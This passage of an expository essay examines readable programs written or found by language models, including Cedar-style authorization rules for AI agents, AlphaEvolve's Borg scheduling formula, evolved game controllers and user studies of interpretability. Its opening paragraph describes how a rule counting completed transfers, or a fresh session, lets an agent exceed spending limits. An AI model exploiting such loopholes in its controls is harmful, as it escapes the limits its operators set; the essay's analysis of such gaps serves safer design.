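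Dogwood rules are also easier to get wrong. InfoQ describes an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a total limit of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the checks run, while a rule that adds up requested transfers refuses the third. The two rules differ by one word, `response` or `request`, and Cedar's analysis tools can't compare them. The limits also apply only within a session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and starting a new session resets the count.

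### Rules drafted from plain English

AWS also lets administrators describe a rule in English and have a language model write it in Cedar. The validator checks that the draft refers to real tools and inputs, and the solver looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. If either finds a problem, the model tries again.

These checks catch a rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", but they miss a sensible draft that doesn't match the requirement. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the English requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule beneath it requires `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The solver could prove that the two differ if someone wrote the English version as a formula, but writing that formula correctly is the same problem as writing the rule correctly.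 A person who reads both lines can see the mistake in a few seconds.

*AutoCedar* (2026) measures how often such drafts are right. Its system first derives a formal target from material that people have reviewed, and links each part of the target to its source sentence. A language model then writes rules, and the solver returns counterexamples until the rules meet the target. The system met the target in all 221 tasks where one was supplied. In 200 other cases, it also had to capture the intended meaning. Its policy was equivalent to the known correct one in 89% of these, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. A reviewer has to catch the remaining errors.

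AWS gives that job to the person responsible for the original document. Its post *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows each generated rule next to its English sentence, and warns that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". The post reports no test of how well people do that job. Cutler and colleagues don't test readers either. They consider Cedar at least as readable as its rivals, but describe this view as subjective.

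Some sentences cannot be turned into rules. A ban on weekend transfers fails because Dogwood cannot refer to days of the week. A requirement that agents "always act in the customer's best financial interest" fails because it does not specify a particular action or input. AWS recommends handling that requirement through the agent's instructions, evaluations and training, so meeting it depends on the opaque model.

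## Google's data-centre scheduler and other programs written by language models

AWS uses a language model to turn written requirements into Cedar rules. A language model can also search for rules that nobody has thought of, as long as a computer can score each attempt. Google has used a rule found this way to run its data centres since at least May 2024.

A Google system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. Every job needs some processing power (CPU) and some memory. Once a machine has run out of memory, its remaining CPU goes to waste because no other job fits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print the rule that reduces this waste:

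```
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem
    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Borg first works out which machines can run the job at all. The rule then gives each of them a score, and Borg generally picks the highest, though it also weighs other objectives. If c is the share of a machine's free CPU that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory, the formula is:

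`score = -(c + m + m/c + c/m)`

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. The rule therefore favours machines whose free CPU and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs, so that neither runs out long before the other. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. For a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, the scores are:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left over |
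|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CPUs, 40 GB | 0.2 | 0.2 | -2.4 | 8 CPUs, 32 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | -3.0 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.2 | -3.6 | 2 CPUs, 32 GB |
| 2 CPUs, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | -4.0 | nothing |

Oddly, the machine in the last row gets the lowest score, even though the job would fill it exactly. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads, which may explain the score, but they don't discuss this case.

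Anyone with a calculator can predict a score. A reader can also prove that measuring memory in megabytes instead of gigabytes never changes a decision, because the rule uses only ratios. Two of the variable names are misleading. "Residual" normally means what is left over, but these variables hold the share that the job takes, so someone who relied on the names would get the rule backwards. The program would also divide by zero if a job requested no memory, although Google may have no such jobs.

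The rule is written in Python, not a DSL, but its task is very narrow, since it takes four numbers and returns one. Borg has already excluded the machines that can't run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine too small for it.

### How AlphaEvolve found the rule

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly edit a program. It works like this:

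1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with a few others for inspiration and their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit, as a passage to find and a passage to replace it with.
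4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database, which favours high scores but keeps some variety, and the process returns to step 2.

For Borg, the search started from the rule Google already used. The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres that replayed past workloads. Google then tested the winning rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and introduced it everywhere. Later measurements showed that it recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

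Neurally Directed Program Search, which produced the racing-car program, needed a trained network to imitate. AlphaEvolve needs only a score.

Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. FunSearch's programs improved the known bounds for the cap set problem, the problem of choosing as many points as possible from an n-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction so that no three lie on a line. In *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one of the programs and noticed a symmetry they had not known about. They then searched only for constructions with that symmetry and improved a bound again. A list of points would have been just as correct, but the symmetry would have been much harder to spot.

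### How much readability mattered to Google

The alternative for Borg was a neural network trained with deep reinforcement learning. Novikov and colleagues write that Google preferred the AlphaEvolve rule because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They call these qualities essential for such an important system but give no figures for the neural network.

Google therefore didn't have to give up any performance to get a readable rule. This fits Rudin's proposal to avoid black boxes when an interpretable model does equally well. It is weaker evidence that Google would accept worse performance for readability, since nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have kept this rule if a network had recovered 1% instead of 0.7%.

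### Programs against language models in games

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) compared Python programs with language models on 16 one-player text games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and 2048. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model, wrote the programs and revised them in response to illegal moves and scores, taking an average of 89 rounds per game. The finished programs play without calling a language model.

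| Player | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Programs | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2-High | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with code to catch illegal moves | 0.745 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning | 0.635 |

The programs' lead over GPT-5.2-High depends on one game, a peg-jumping puzzle in which they scored 1.000 against 0.429. Without it, GPT-5.2-High would lead by 0.872 to 0.861. Overall, the programs won three games, lost five and tied eight. Lou and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2-High only five times per game because of the cost, compared with 20 times for the programs. Still, a small model's programs roughly matched a much stronger model and cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

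These programs are not all short. The main function for Minesweeper has about 220 lines, including comments. It deduces which squares must be safe, and if there are none, it estimates the risk of each remaining square and picks the lowest. A patient reader can follow the code and will find that it always assumes ten mines. If the program has located four mines and 20 squares remain unknown, it calculates a risk of (10 - 4)/20, or 30%, for a square with no numbers beside it. On a board with 15 mines, the correct figure is 11/20, or 55%, so the program might choose that square over a safer one. A comment states the assumption, and an engineer could fix it by changing one line. Lou and colleagues do not test whether people can read the programs, and present them mainly as cheaper and better players.

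Games with an opponent are harder because a good move depends on what the other player does. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a collection of programs for such games over 20 rounds. In each round, the method calculates the best mixture of the programs so far, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a new program to beat that mixture.

They tested the results in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 hand-written opponents, many of which have patterns that a good player can exploit. The score is a player's average winnings minus its worst loss to any opponent. The best version of the method scored 122, a neural network trained in a similar loop scored -532, and a language model that predicted every throw scored 126. In a simple form of poker, against only three opponents, the best version scored 45, the neural network scored -45, and a nearly unbeatable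 mathematical strategy that doesn't adapt to weak opponents scored 40.

The poker program adapts in a way that a reader can follow. It keeps an estimate p of how often the opponent folds, and values a raise roughly as:

`value = p * pot + (1 - p) * result if called`

If the pot holds 10 chips, the opponent folds 60% of the time, and the hand loses 8 chips on average when called, the expected value of bluffing is 6 - 3.2 = 2.8 chips, so bluffing is profitable. Against an opponent who never folds, the value is -8, and the program stops bluffing.

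The best rock-paper-scissors program is harder to follow. It combines 32 predictors, each based on its own assumption about how the opponent plays, and weights their votes by the fifth power of their recent scores. A predictor with twice the score of another therefore has 32 times the influence. In Lipton's terms, the program is decomposable, because each predictor can be explained separately, but hardly simulatable, because working out a single throw by hand means running all 32. Hennes and colleagues asked whether such programs are demonstrably easier to interpret than networks, and their evidence is their own reading of the best programs.

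### What the claims of interpretability rest on

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a neural network, but its average reward was lower (144 against 214). If they measured success on the ten attempts they used to score programs during the search, the difference in success rate is one landing.

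The paper claims that the program is more interpretable than the network. As evidence, it compares the program's 59 lines with the network's roughly 10,000 parameters and describes what the program does. It also lists cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, as a measure but reports no values for it. Lines and parameters are different units, and a 59-line program could still be confusing.

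The printed code is also a simplified excerpt. It has separate rules for high, middle and low altitudes, and the low-altitude rules check only the falling speed and the horizontal position. Under these rules, a spacecraft that had already landed slightly to the right of centre would keep firing its right engine. The full program has extra rules for when the legs touch the ground, which presumably prevent this. Someone who checked only the excerpt would report a fault that the full program may not have.

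*Glia* makes understandable designs an explicit goal. Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI could design parts of a computer system as well as a human expert, and whether people would find the designs clear and insightful. Their main task was to route users' requests among several graphics processors (GPUs) running a language model. The memory a request needs grows as the model writes its answer, and the router doesn't know in advance how long the answer will be. A GPU that runs out of memory evicts its newest request, which must then restart.

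Glia consists of two language-model agents. One runs experiments and studies the logs, and the other asks it questions. After about ten unsuccessful attempts, the first agent measured where the time went and found that 26% of requests were restarting. It then wrote a router that reserves memory for 1.6 times the length of the prompt and sends the request only to a GPU that would still have 3% of its memory free. The router also handles short prompts first. The average response time fell from 40 seconds to under 23. Glia took less than two hours, while a human expert had needed over two weeks to reach similar insights.

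The rule is easy to test by hand. For a prompt of 50 tokens (word fragments), it reserves room for 80. One of the agent's own examples is a 50-token prompt with a 1,500-token answer, for which the reserve would be far too small. The router reduces restarts but does not prevent them all.

Hamadanian and colleagues also gave the task to FunSearch, and they print both routers. Glia's has about 75 lines, including comments, and two adjustable settings, while FunSearch's has almost 200 lines and 13 named settings. With a budget of 100 simulations, response times were on average 1.3 times as long with FunSearch's routers as with those from Glia's best versions. A readable design did not reduce performance here, and the AI's search method greatly affected what it wrote. The people who built Glia, three of whom work at the company Glia AI, judged its programs to be clearer but did not test whether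 other readers agreed.

They are right that nobody can easily tell which parts of the FunSearch router matter. The router calculates a score for sending a request to each GPU and picks the GPU with the lowest score. If the request has restarted once, the router multiplies every GPU's score by 0.4. This step has no effect, because it can't change which score is lowest and the router doesn't use the scores for anything else. Yet the program's opening comment lists it among the key features.

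Glia's comments can mislead too. According to one, the router stops when it can't place the oldest waiting request, so that requests are served fairly in order of arrival. But the program sorts requests by length, so a long prompt could wait indefinitely while shorter ones keep arriving. Like explanations added to an opaque model, such comments may not match what the program does, so a reviewer has to check the code itself.

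### Whether the programs stay short

The programs vary greatly in length:

| Program | Lines |
|---|---|
| Borg rule | 7 |
| Spacecraft landing | 59 |
| Glia's router | about 75 |
| FunSearch's router | almost 200 |
| Minesweeper, main function | about 220 |

An AlphaEvolve experiment on matrix multiplication gives the clearest measurement of program growth. Novikov and colleagues started with a standard program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, and they print every change AlphaEvolve made to it. After 15 successful edits, the program was 150 lines longer. The additions include random noise, several new penalties and a step that replaces some values at random. Finding out which of them helped would take further experiments. Nobody has to understand the program to trust its results, because a mathematician can check them directly. One result is a method for multiplying two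 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

Guo and colleagues suggest that longer searches make programs simpler. They write that extending the search from 45 to 200 calls to the language model cut the program from 80 lines to 59. But their table of results gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search, which would mean the program grew. In the same table, the better-scoring methods produced longer programs, so the claim needs better evidence.

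Growth of this kind is an old problem in evolutionary search. An edit that adds a useless line doesn't lower the score, so nothing removes it, and such lines accumulate. Engineers can counteract this by penalising length, as CORELS does for each rule. AlphaEvolve lets users add a language model's grade of each program's simplicity to the scores. AutoHarness tells its model to keep the code concise, but it still produced the 220-line function. The Borg rule probably stayed short mainly because its task was narrow.

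### One restricted language for fourteen games

A DSL limits length in another way, by making it practical to try the short programs first. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, designed one small language for characters in 14 video games, including football, dodgeball and a maze. A character can move, use an object, measure distances and choose between actions. The language contains a single number, 2.5, which programs can double or multiply. This is the program for the maze, where `x2` doubles a value and `#0` stands for each direction the character might take:

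```
(if (or (< 2.5 (x2 (raydist (dir self))))
        (< (distance self goal) (x2 (raydist (to goal)))))
    (goto goal)
    (go (maxDirection
          (* (raydist #0)
             (* (alignment #0 (to goal))
                (alignment #0 (- (right (to goal))
                                 (from goal))))))))
```

`raydist` measures how far the character can move in a given direction before hitting something. The character heads for the goal if it has more than 1.25 units of free space ahead, or if the goal is less than twice as far away as the first obstacle in the goal's direction. Otherwise it chooses the direction with the highest product of free space and two measures of alignment.

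The program alone doesn't show whether the character ever retreats, because that depends on how the language defines `alignment`. If it is the usual cosine, it is negative for opposite directions, so turning around reverses the sign of both measures and leaves their product unchanged. The character would then pick whichever of the two directions had more free space. If `alignment` is never negative, the character would not turn away from the goal. Gumin and colleagues saw it escape from narrow dead ends, which fits the cosine.

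They compared three ways of finding programs, with 20 minutes for each game. The first tries every short program in turn, without a language model. The second uses a coding agent based on GPT-5.5, which writes and tests programs freely. The third, agentic sketching, has the agent write an outline with a gap and then fills the gap by exhaustive search.

| Method | Average score (exhaustive search = 1) | Programs tested per game |
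|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 1.00 | about 2 million |
| Coding agent | 0.76 | about 540 |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | about 170,000 |

The exhaustive search ran on a laptop and still beat the agent. Small languages make such a search possible, but only if it skips redundant programs. Gumin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy language in which an expression is either x or f(E, E), where each E is an expression. There are 5 expressions up to three levels deep, 677 up to five levels and 458,330 up to six. Banning f from the second position reduces the 458,330 to six. The real language has milder restrictions, such as a ban on `(not (not A))`, which means the same as `A`.

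The agent had to use the same language as the exhaustive search, but it wrote longer programs. The largest program it tried in each game averaged 69 elements, compared with 21 for the exhaustive search. The experiment compares ways of searching within one DSL, so it doesn't show how the agent would have done in Python. Gumin and colleagues mention that Jiayi Weng used a coding agent to write Python controllers whose scores rivalled those of neural networks, but they did not run that method on their games.

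The DSL's restrictions also limited the programs' scores. A neural network trained for each game scored higher on average than any of the program searches, mostly because of two games. In one of them, the character scores by pressing a button, and the DSL prevented programs from pressing it as rapidly as the network did. Agentic sketching beat the network in 10 of the 14 games, tied in one and lost in three. Gumin and colleagues say their main limitation is the DSL's lack of numbers, which prevents a program from setting its own thresholds or timing. They present their programs as easy for game designers to read and edit, but did not test this with any designers.

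### A readable program with an opaque author

In all of these projects except the purely exhaustive search, an opaque model wrote at least part of a program that people can read. Google can check the Borg rule without understanding Gemini, by inspecting its seven lines, testing them in a simulator and measuring the result. A hidden flaw in Gemini matters only if it affects those lines or something they depend on.

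Human authors can usually give a reason for each choice, but the reader lacks those reasons here. The formula gives c and m equal weight, and the only known justification is that this version scored well in the simulator. If the simulator had treated memory shortages unrealistically, the rule might have scored well because of that flaw, and reading the rule would not necessarily have revealed the problem. People therefore have to review the evaluator as carefully as the program.

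Some programs are hard to understand even for experts who know the language. Google has used AlphaEvolve to redesign circuits for its AI chips in Verilog, the standard language for hardware. An early change removed some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers checked it. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that a later one was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of chips. Chip designers can verify by computer that a new circuit does the same job as the old one, so they can use it without finding it intuitive. Borg's rule has no reference to be checked against in this way, so it is more important that people can read it.

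Programs from an AI may also change more often than programs from people. When Hamadanian and colleagues changed the hardware and the kind of requests, the human expert's router, which had worked well on the original task, did worse than standard methods. Glia wrote a new router that met the required response time in all ten trials. The researchers suggest running Glia periodically to keep the router up to date as conditions change. Each new version would need a fresh review, and finding a mistake like the comment about fairness takes much longer than writing it.

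## Experiments on whether people understand explicit models better

The racing controller, the factory scheduler, Cedar and Glia's router were all presented as readable, but no tests on readers were reported. In tests by other researchers, people usually predicted a model's output better when they had a short explicit version of it to read. In some experiments, though, reading the model made them worse at the task itself or less likely to correct a mistake.

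### DSLs against general-purpose languages

In 2005, Mernik and colleagues called measuring the benefits of DSLs an open problem. Kosar, Mernik and Carver (2012), in *Program comprehension of domain-specific and general-purpose languages*, note that most beliefs about DSLs came from developers' own impressions. They ran several experiments with a common design, in which programmers answered questions about programs that solved similar problems, some written in a DSL and others in a general-purpose language with a library for the same domain. The programmers answered more accurately and efficiently with the DSLs.

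Programmers normally read code in an editor that helps them navigate it, so testing them without one could give a misleading result. Kosar, Gaberc and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments in 2018 with editing tools, and participants again understood programs better in the DSLs. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Program Comprehension of Domain-Specific and General-Purpose Languages* (2021), a review of the replication, notes that the participants had never used the DSL before, so the results may understate its advantage. The review puts the burden of proof on people who doubt that DSLs help, but it also suggests comparing well-designed DSLs with badly designed ones, of which it says there are many.

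*Can a domain-specific language improve program structure comprehension of data pipelines?* (2026) examines programs that handle data, and argues that domain experts can contribute to a shared project only if they understand the structure of its existing code. In *Comprehension vs. Adoption*, Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2026) evaluate a language workbench, a tool for people who build domain-specific languages.

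The comparisons between DSLs and general-purpose languages support the premise that a familiar vocabulary helps readers. They provide little evidence about networks, because general-purpose code is also explicit. A programmer who finds the DSL version easier can still work through the general-purpose version line by line.

### Michie's three criteria

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses its hypothesis in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches that hypothesis to a person, who then performs the task better than someone who has studied only the training data.

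A network that classifies birds meets the weak criterion. CORELS, which prints three rules for predicting reoffending, meets the strong one. It would meet the ultra-strong criterion only if people who read those rules predicted new cases better than people who studied the 6,907 records.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, turned this into an experiment. They define the comprehensibility of a program for a group of people as their average accuracy in classifying new cases after studying the program briefly and then putting it away. (In practice they were less strict. In their first experiment, the program appeared again beside the first question.)

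That first experiment tested what makes a program easy to understand. The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a language for writing logical rules. In slightly plainer notation, one of the programs was:

```
p(A, C)  if p1(A, B) and p1(B, C)
p1(A, B) if father(A, B)
p1(A, B) if mother(A, B)
```

The last two lines define `p1` as "is a parent of". The first line defines `p` as "is a parent of a parent of", or "is a grandparent of". The students also received a family tree and answered seven questions, such as whether `p(john, harry)` is true.

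Some students saw programs with the names `father` and `mother`, and others saw meaningless codes instead. Familiar names made the programs easier to understand. Muggleton and colleagues also removed the helper `p1` from some programs, which lengthened grandparent from three rules to four and great-grandparent from three to eight. The helper made a noticeable difference only for great-grandparent with coded names, when students did not have to name the relation until after the questions. Even then the evidence was weak (p = 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time).

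The students also had to say which relation each program described. These are their average scores out of seven:

| Program | Named correctly | Score | Named wrongly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 students | 6.68 | 46 students | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised the relation did better on every program. Asking students to name the relation before the questions did not help them, so recognising it may not have caused the higher scores. Students named the relation correctly least often for the grandfather program, even though it was the shortest, perhaps because they all saw it first.

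The ancestor program was the hardest to use, although it never had more than four rules. It is recursive, meaning its definition refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of some ancestor of Y. The great-grandparent program had up to twice as many rules but much better scores, so length is a poor measure of how hard a program is to understand.

### A learned rule that people could not find themselves

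The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry, in which certain pairs of substances react and give off heat. A system called Metagol learned the rules from a few positive and negative examples. The 43 participants were again students who knew Prolog.

One group of 22 students first saw only the examples. Thirteen of them tried to write down the rule, and one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of seven on a first test. They then read Metagol's rules and averaged 5.24 on a second, equivalent test.

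Some of this improvement could have come from practice. The second group of 21 students controls for that, because they did an unrelated task and then went straight to the rules. They scored 4.33, which is not significantly below 5.24 and far above 1.76.

The score of 1.76 understates how much the students learned from the examples. Five of the seven questions asked whether a statement was true, so guessing should score about 2.5. Students in the first experiment could answer "don't know", and many in the second probably did the same. Even if everyone had guessed, the rules would still have given a clear advantage.

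*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still cites this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. It recommends the same kind of test for AI systems that do science, because a language model can write a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its conclusion. If people can use an explanation correctly on new cases, they have at least learned something true from it.

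The experiment was narrow, however. The readers had training in logic, the program had four rules, and the alternative was no explanation. The experiment shows that some rules are hard to discover but easy to apply. It doesn't compare rules with other ways of presenting what a machine has learned.

Muggleton and colleagues review a few studies that do make such comparisons. Huysmans and colleagues found that people were faster and more accurate with decision tables than with trees or rules. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared rule lists, which have to be read in order, with sets of independent rules. People described the outcomes three times as accurately from the sets. Cedar's rules have no order, but CORELS produces ordered lists, so its three rules may not be in the easiest form for a judge to read.

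### Learned rules that made players worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) investigated whether learned rules could also do harm. They began with noughts and crosses, where explanations had no consistent effect on students, schoolchildren or online workers. Most of the adults already played well, and the children could not take in so much information.

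They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns to capture nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Every position corresponds to one in noughts and crosses, but the winning combinations no longer appear as lines.

A learning program called MIPlain found the rules for winning. They use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. In plain English, the rules are:

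- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, and from which the game can reach a position where you have no pairs and the two-move rule applies.

The two-move rule works because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs. If the opponent also had a pair, they could complete it and win first, so the rule excludes that case.

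Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others and then chose moves in 15 more. During training, everyone found out which moves were right, and half of the participants also saw written and visual explanations based on MIPlain's rules. Ai and colleagues excluded people whose initial scores were unusually high or low, then mainly compared two groups of 29 online workers.

The explanations made no difference to wins in one move, improved performance on wins in two moves (p = 0.028), and reduced it on wins in three moves (p = 0.005). All the rules were correct, and the same people read them, so the harm came from the three-move rule's complexity or the way the explanation presented it. A player who remembers "get one pair" and forgets the rest might well choose a worse move than a player with no rule. None of the written answers that Ai and colleagues collected described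 the three-move strategy well.

They explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which has two limits. The first concerns learning. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible rules, and estimate the number of possibilities as:

`B = m^n * p^((1 + j)*n)`

Here n is the number of clauses, or separate rules, in a program, m is the number of clause templates, p is the number of basic concepts used to build clauses, and j is the maximum number of conditions in a clause. For this game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each additional clause multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2^3 = 32. Two clauses give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million and seven give about 34 billion. From participants' written answers, Ai and colleagues estimated that the online workers could handle two clauses and a group of students four, compared with the seven in the three-move rule.

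The second limit is that a rule helps only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem without it. The researchers estimate mental work by counting the symbols a computer handles while it runs the rule. A board counts as ten symbols, one for the board itself and one for each place on it, and finding a single legal move comes to 34. The one-move rule saves no work because players look for a winning move anyway, but the two-move rule saves work by letting them count pairs instead of imagining every reply.

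This account fits the results, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on clauses from the same experiments they use to confirm it. Their student sample is too small to settle the question, with only nine students in the main analysis, seven with explanations and two without. The task also differs from an audit because players had to learn a strategy and later use it from memory, while someone checking a program can keep the text open.

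Breaking a complex rule into parts may help people understand it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) shows that the order of lessons matters for some tasks, and that explaining one task can improve how well people understand the next. Better wording may not be enough. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by a language model are not yet sufficient to teach people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples to ask about.

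### A price formula with a visible fault

The largest of these experiments involved 3,800 people and a formula much simpler than most programs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked online workers in the United States to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In its smaller version, the model was:

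`price = constant + 350,000*bathrooms + 1,000*(square feet)`

A larger version used eight facts about each apartment, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight facts, and the larger and smaller versions gave the same rounded prediction wherever they were compared. Any difference in behaviour should therefore come from how the researchers presented the model.

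In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-fact formula were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst, behind even the people who saw no formula. Eight weighted terms were already too many for people without special training to use.

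Seeing the small formula did not make people follow the model more closely, although they would have done better on average by copying its predictions for ordinary apartments.

Finally, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether participants could spot the model's mistakes, using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula ignores the number of bedrooms, so it values this apartment at $700,000 more than one of the same size with a single bathroom. A sensible person should estimate a price well below the model's, but participants who could see the formula corrected the model's price less than those who could not.

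Three more experiments tried to find out why:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the unusual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original design | smaller correction |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | smaller correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimate before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | half received a warning about the layout | smaller correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

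The second experiment ruled out confusion over New York's high prices as the explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes for the pattern that remained. The first is information overload, in which people busy with the numbers in the formula may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. Someone who understands the formula correctly guesses that the model will give a very high price, and that guess then raises their own estimate. People without the formula assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses of its price were too low, which gave them a better starting point for their own estimates.

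The fourth experiment left out the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, but the harm remained, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Warning people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed most of the difference, which fits the overload explanation. But the warning identified the problem for them, and in real use people would need another way to recognise unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this.

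A simpler precaution is to have people make their own estimate first, as in the third experiment. A judge could do this before opening a risk score. Rudin expects judges who can see a formula to notice what it ignores. These results suggest that seeing the formula might not be enough, at least for people with no training, and that a reminder of what it leaves out would help. Judges may behave differently from online workers, who were paid $1.00 to $2.50 for the task.

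The researchers' own use of the formula supports the case for readable models. They chose the unusual apartments because they could see from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they write that this would have been harder with a black box. Participants with the same formula on the screen missed its effect on a particular apartment, but they were trying to name a price, while the researchers were experts looking for a weakness.

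### Letting a language model stand in for the reader

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, which may be why they are so rare for programmatic policies. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper measure called the LINT (LLM-based interpretability) score. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a program and a description of its DSL, then explains in plain English what the program does.
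2. Another model checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon or step-by-step coding instructions. If it does, the first model tries again.
3. A third model writes a new program from the explanation alone.
4. A computer runs both programs and measures how similarly they behave, for example by the share of situations in which they choose the same action.

A high score means that the English explanation preserved the important behaviour. The check in the second step matters because an explanation could otherwise list every weight of a network, and the third model could then rebuild the network perfectly without anyone having understood it.

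Bashir and colleagues first tested LINT on ten ordinary C programs, such as one that sorts a list, and on deliberately unreadable programs for the same problems. The unreadable programs had all won prizes in an obfuscated-code contest. GPT-4 rebuilt every ordinary program and none of the unreadable ones.

Bashir and colleagues then used 20 policies, written in a small DSL, for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources and build armies. To make the policies harder to read, they added lines that have no effect, such as an order to collect resources that applies only to units that can't collect them. Without these lines, the rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals about 94% of the time. This fell to 87% with 10 useless lines and 73% with 23.

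A different policy picked at random from the same 20 also agreed with the original 73% of the time, because much of the game consists of workers collecting resources. By this measure, explaining a heavily padded program was no better than guessing. Programs can also acquire padding unintentionally, as in FunSearch's router, which multiplied every score by 0.4.

### Checking LINT against people

A low score for obfuscated code doesn't prove that LINT measures what people understand. *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, a later version by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, therefore adds two studies with people who had some programming experience. Sixty participants read MicroRTS policies, and 33 read policies for Karel, a robot on a grid. They rated each program from 1 (hardest to interpret) to 5 (easiest) and then chose which of several videos showed its behaviour.

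These are the results for Karel:

| Policy | LINT | Average rating | Correct video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.93 | 4.3 | 75% |
| Maze | 0.63 | 4.0 | 69% |
| FourCorners | 0.01 | 2.9 | 56% |
| Seeder | 0.02 | 2.5 | 66% |
| TopOff | 0.05 | 3.1 | 31% |

LINT separates the two policies that people found easy from the three they found hard, but it is much less useful within those groups. It gives Maze a far higher score than Seeder, yet almost the same share of people picked the right video for both. Some participants said they could easily rule out the wrong videos for Seeder, so its 66% success rate may overstate how well people understood the policy.

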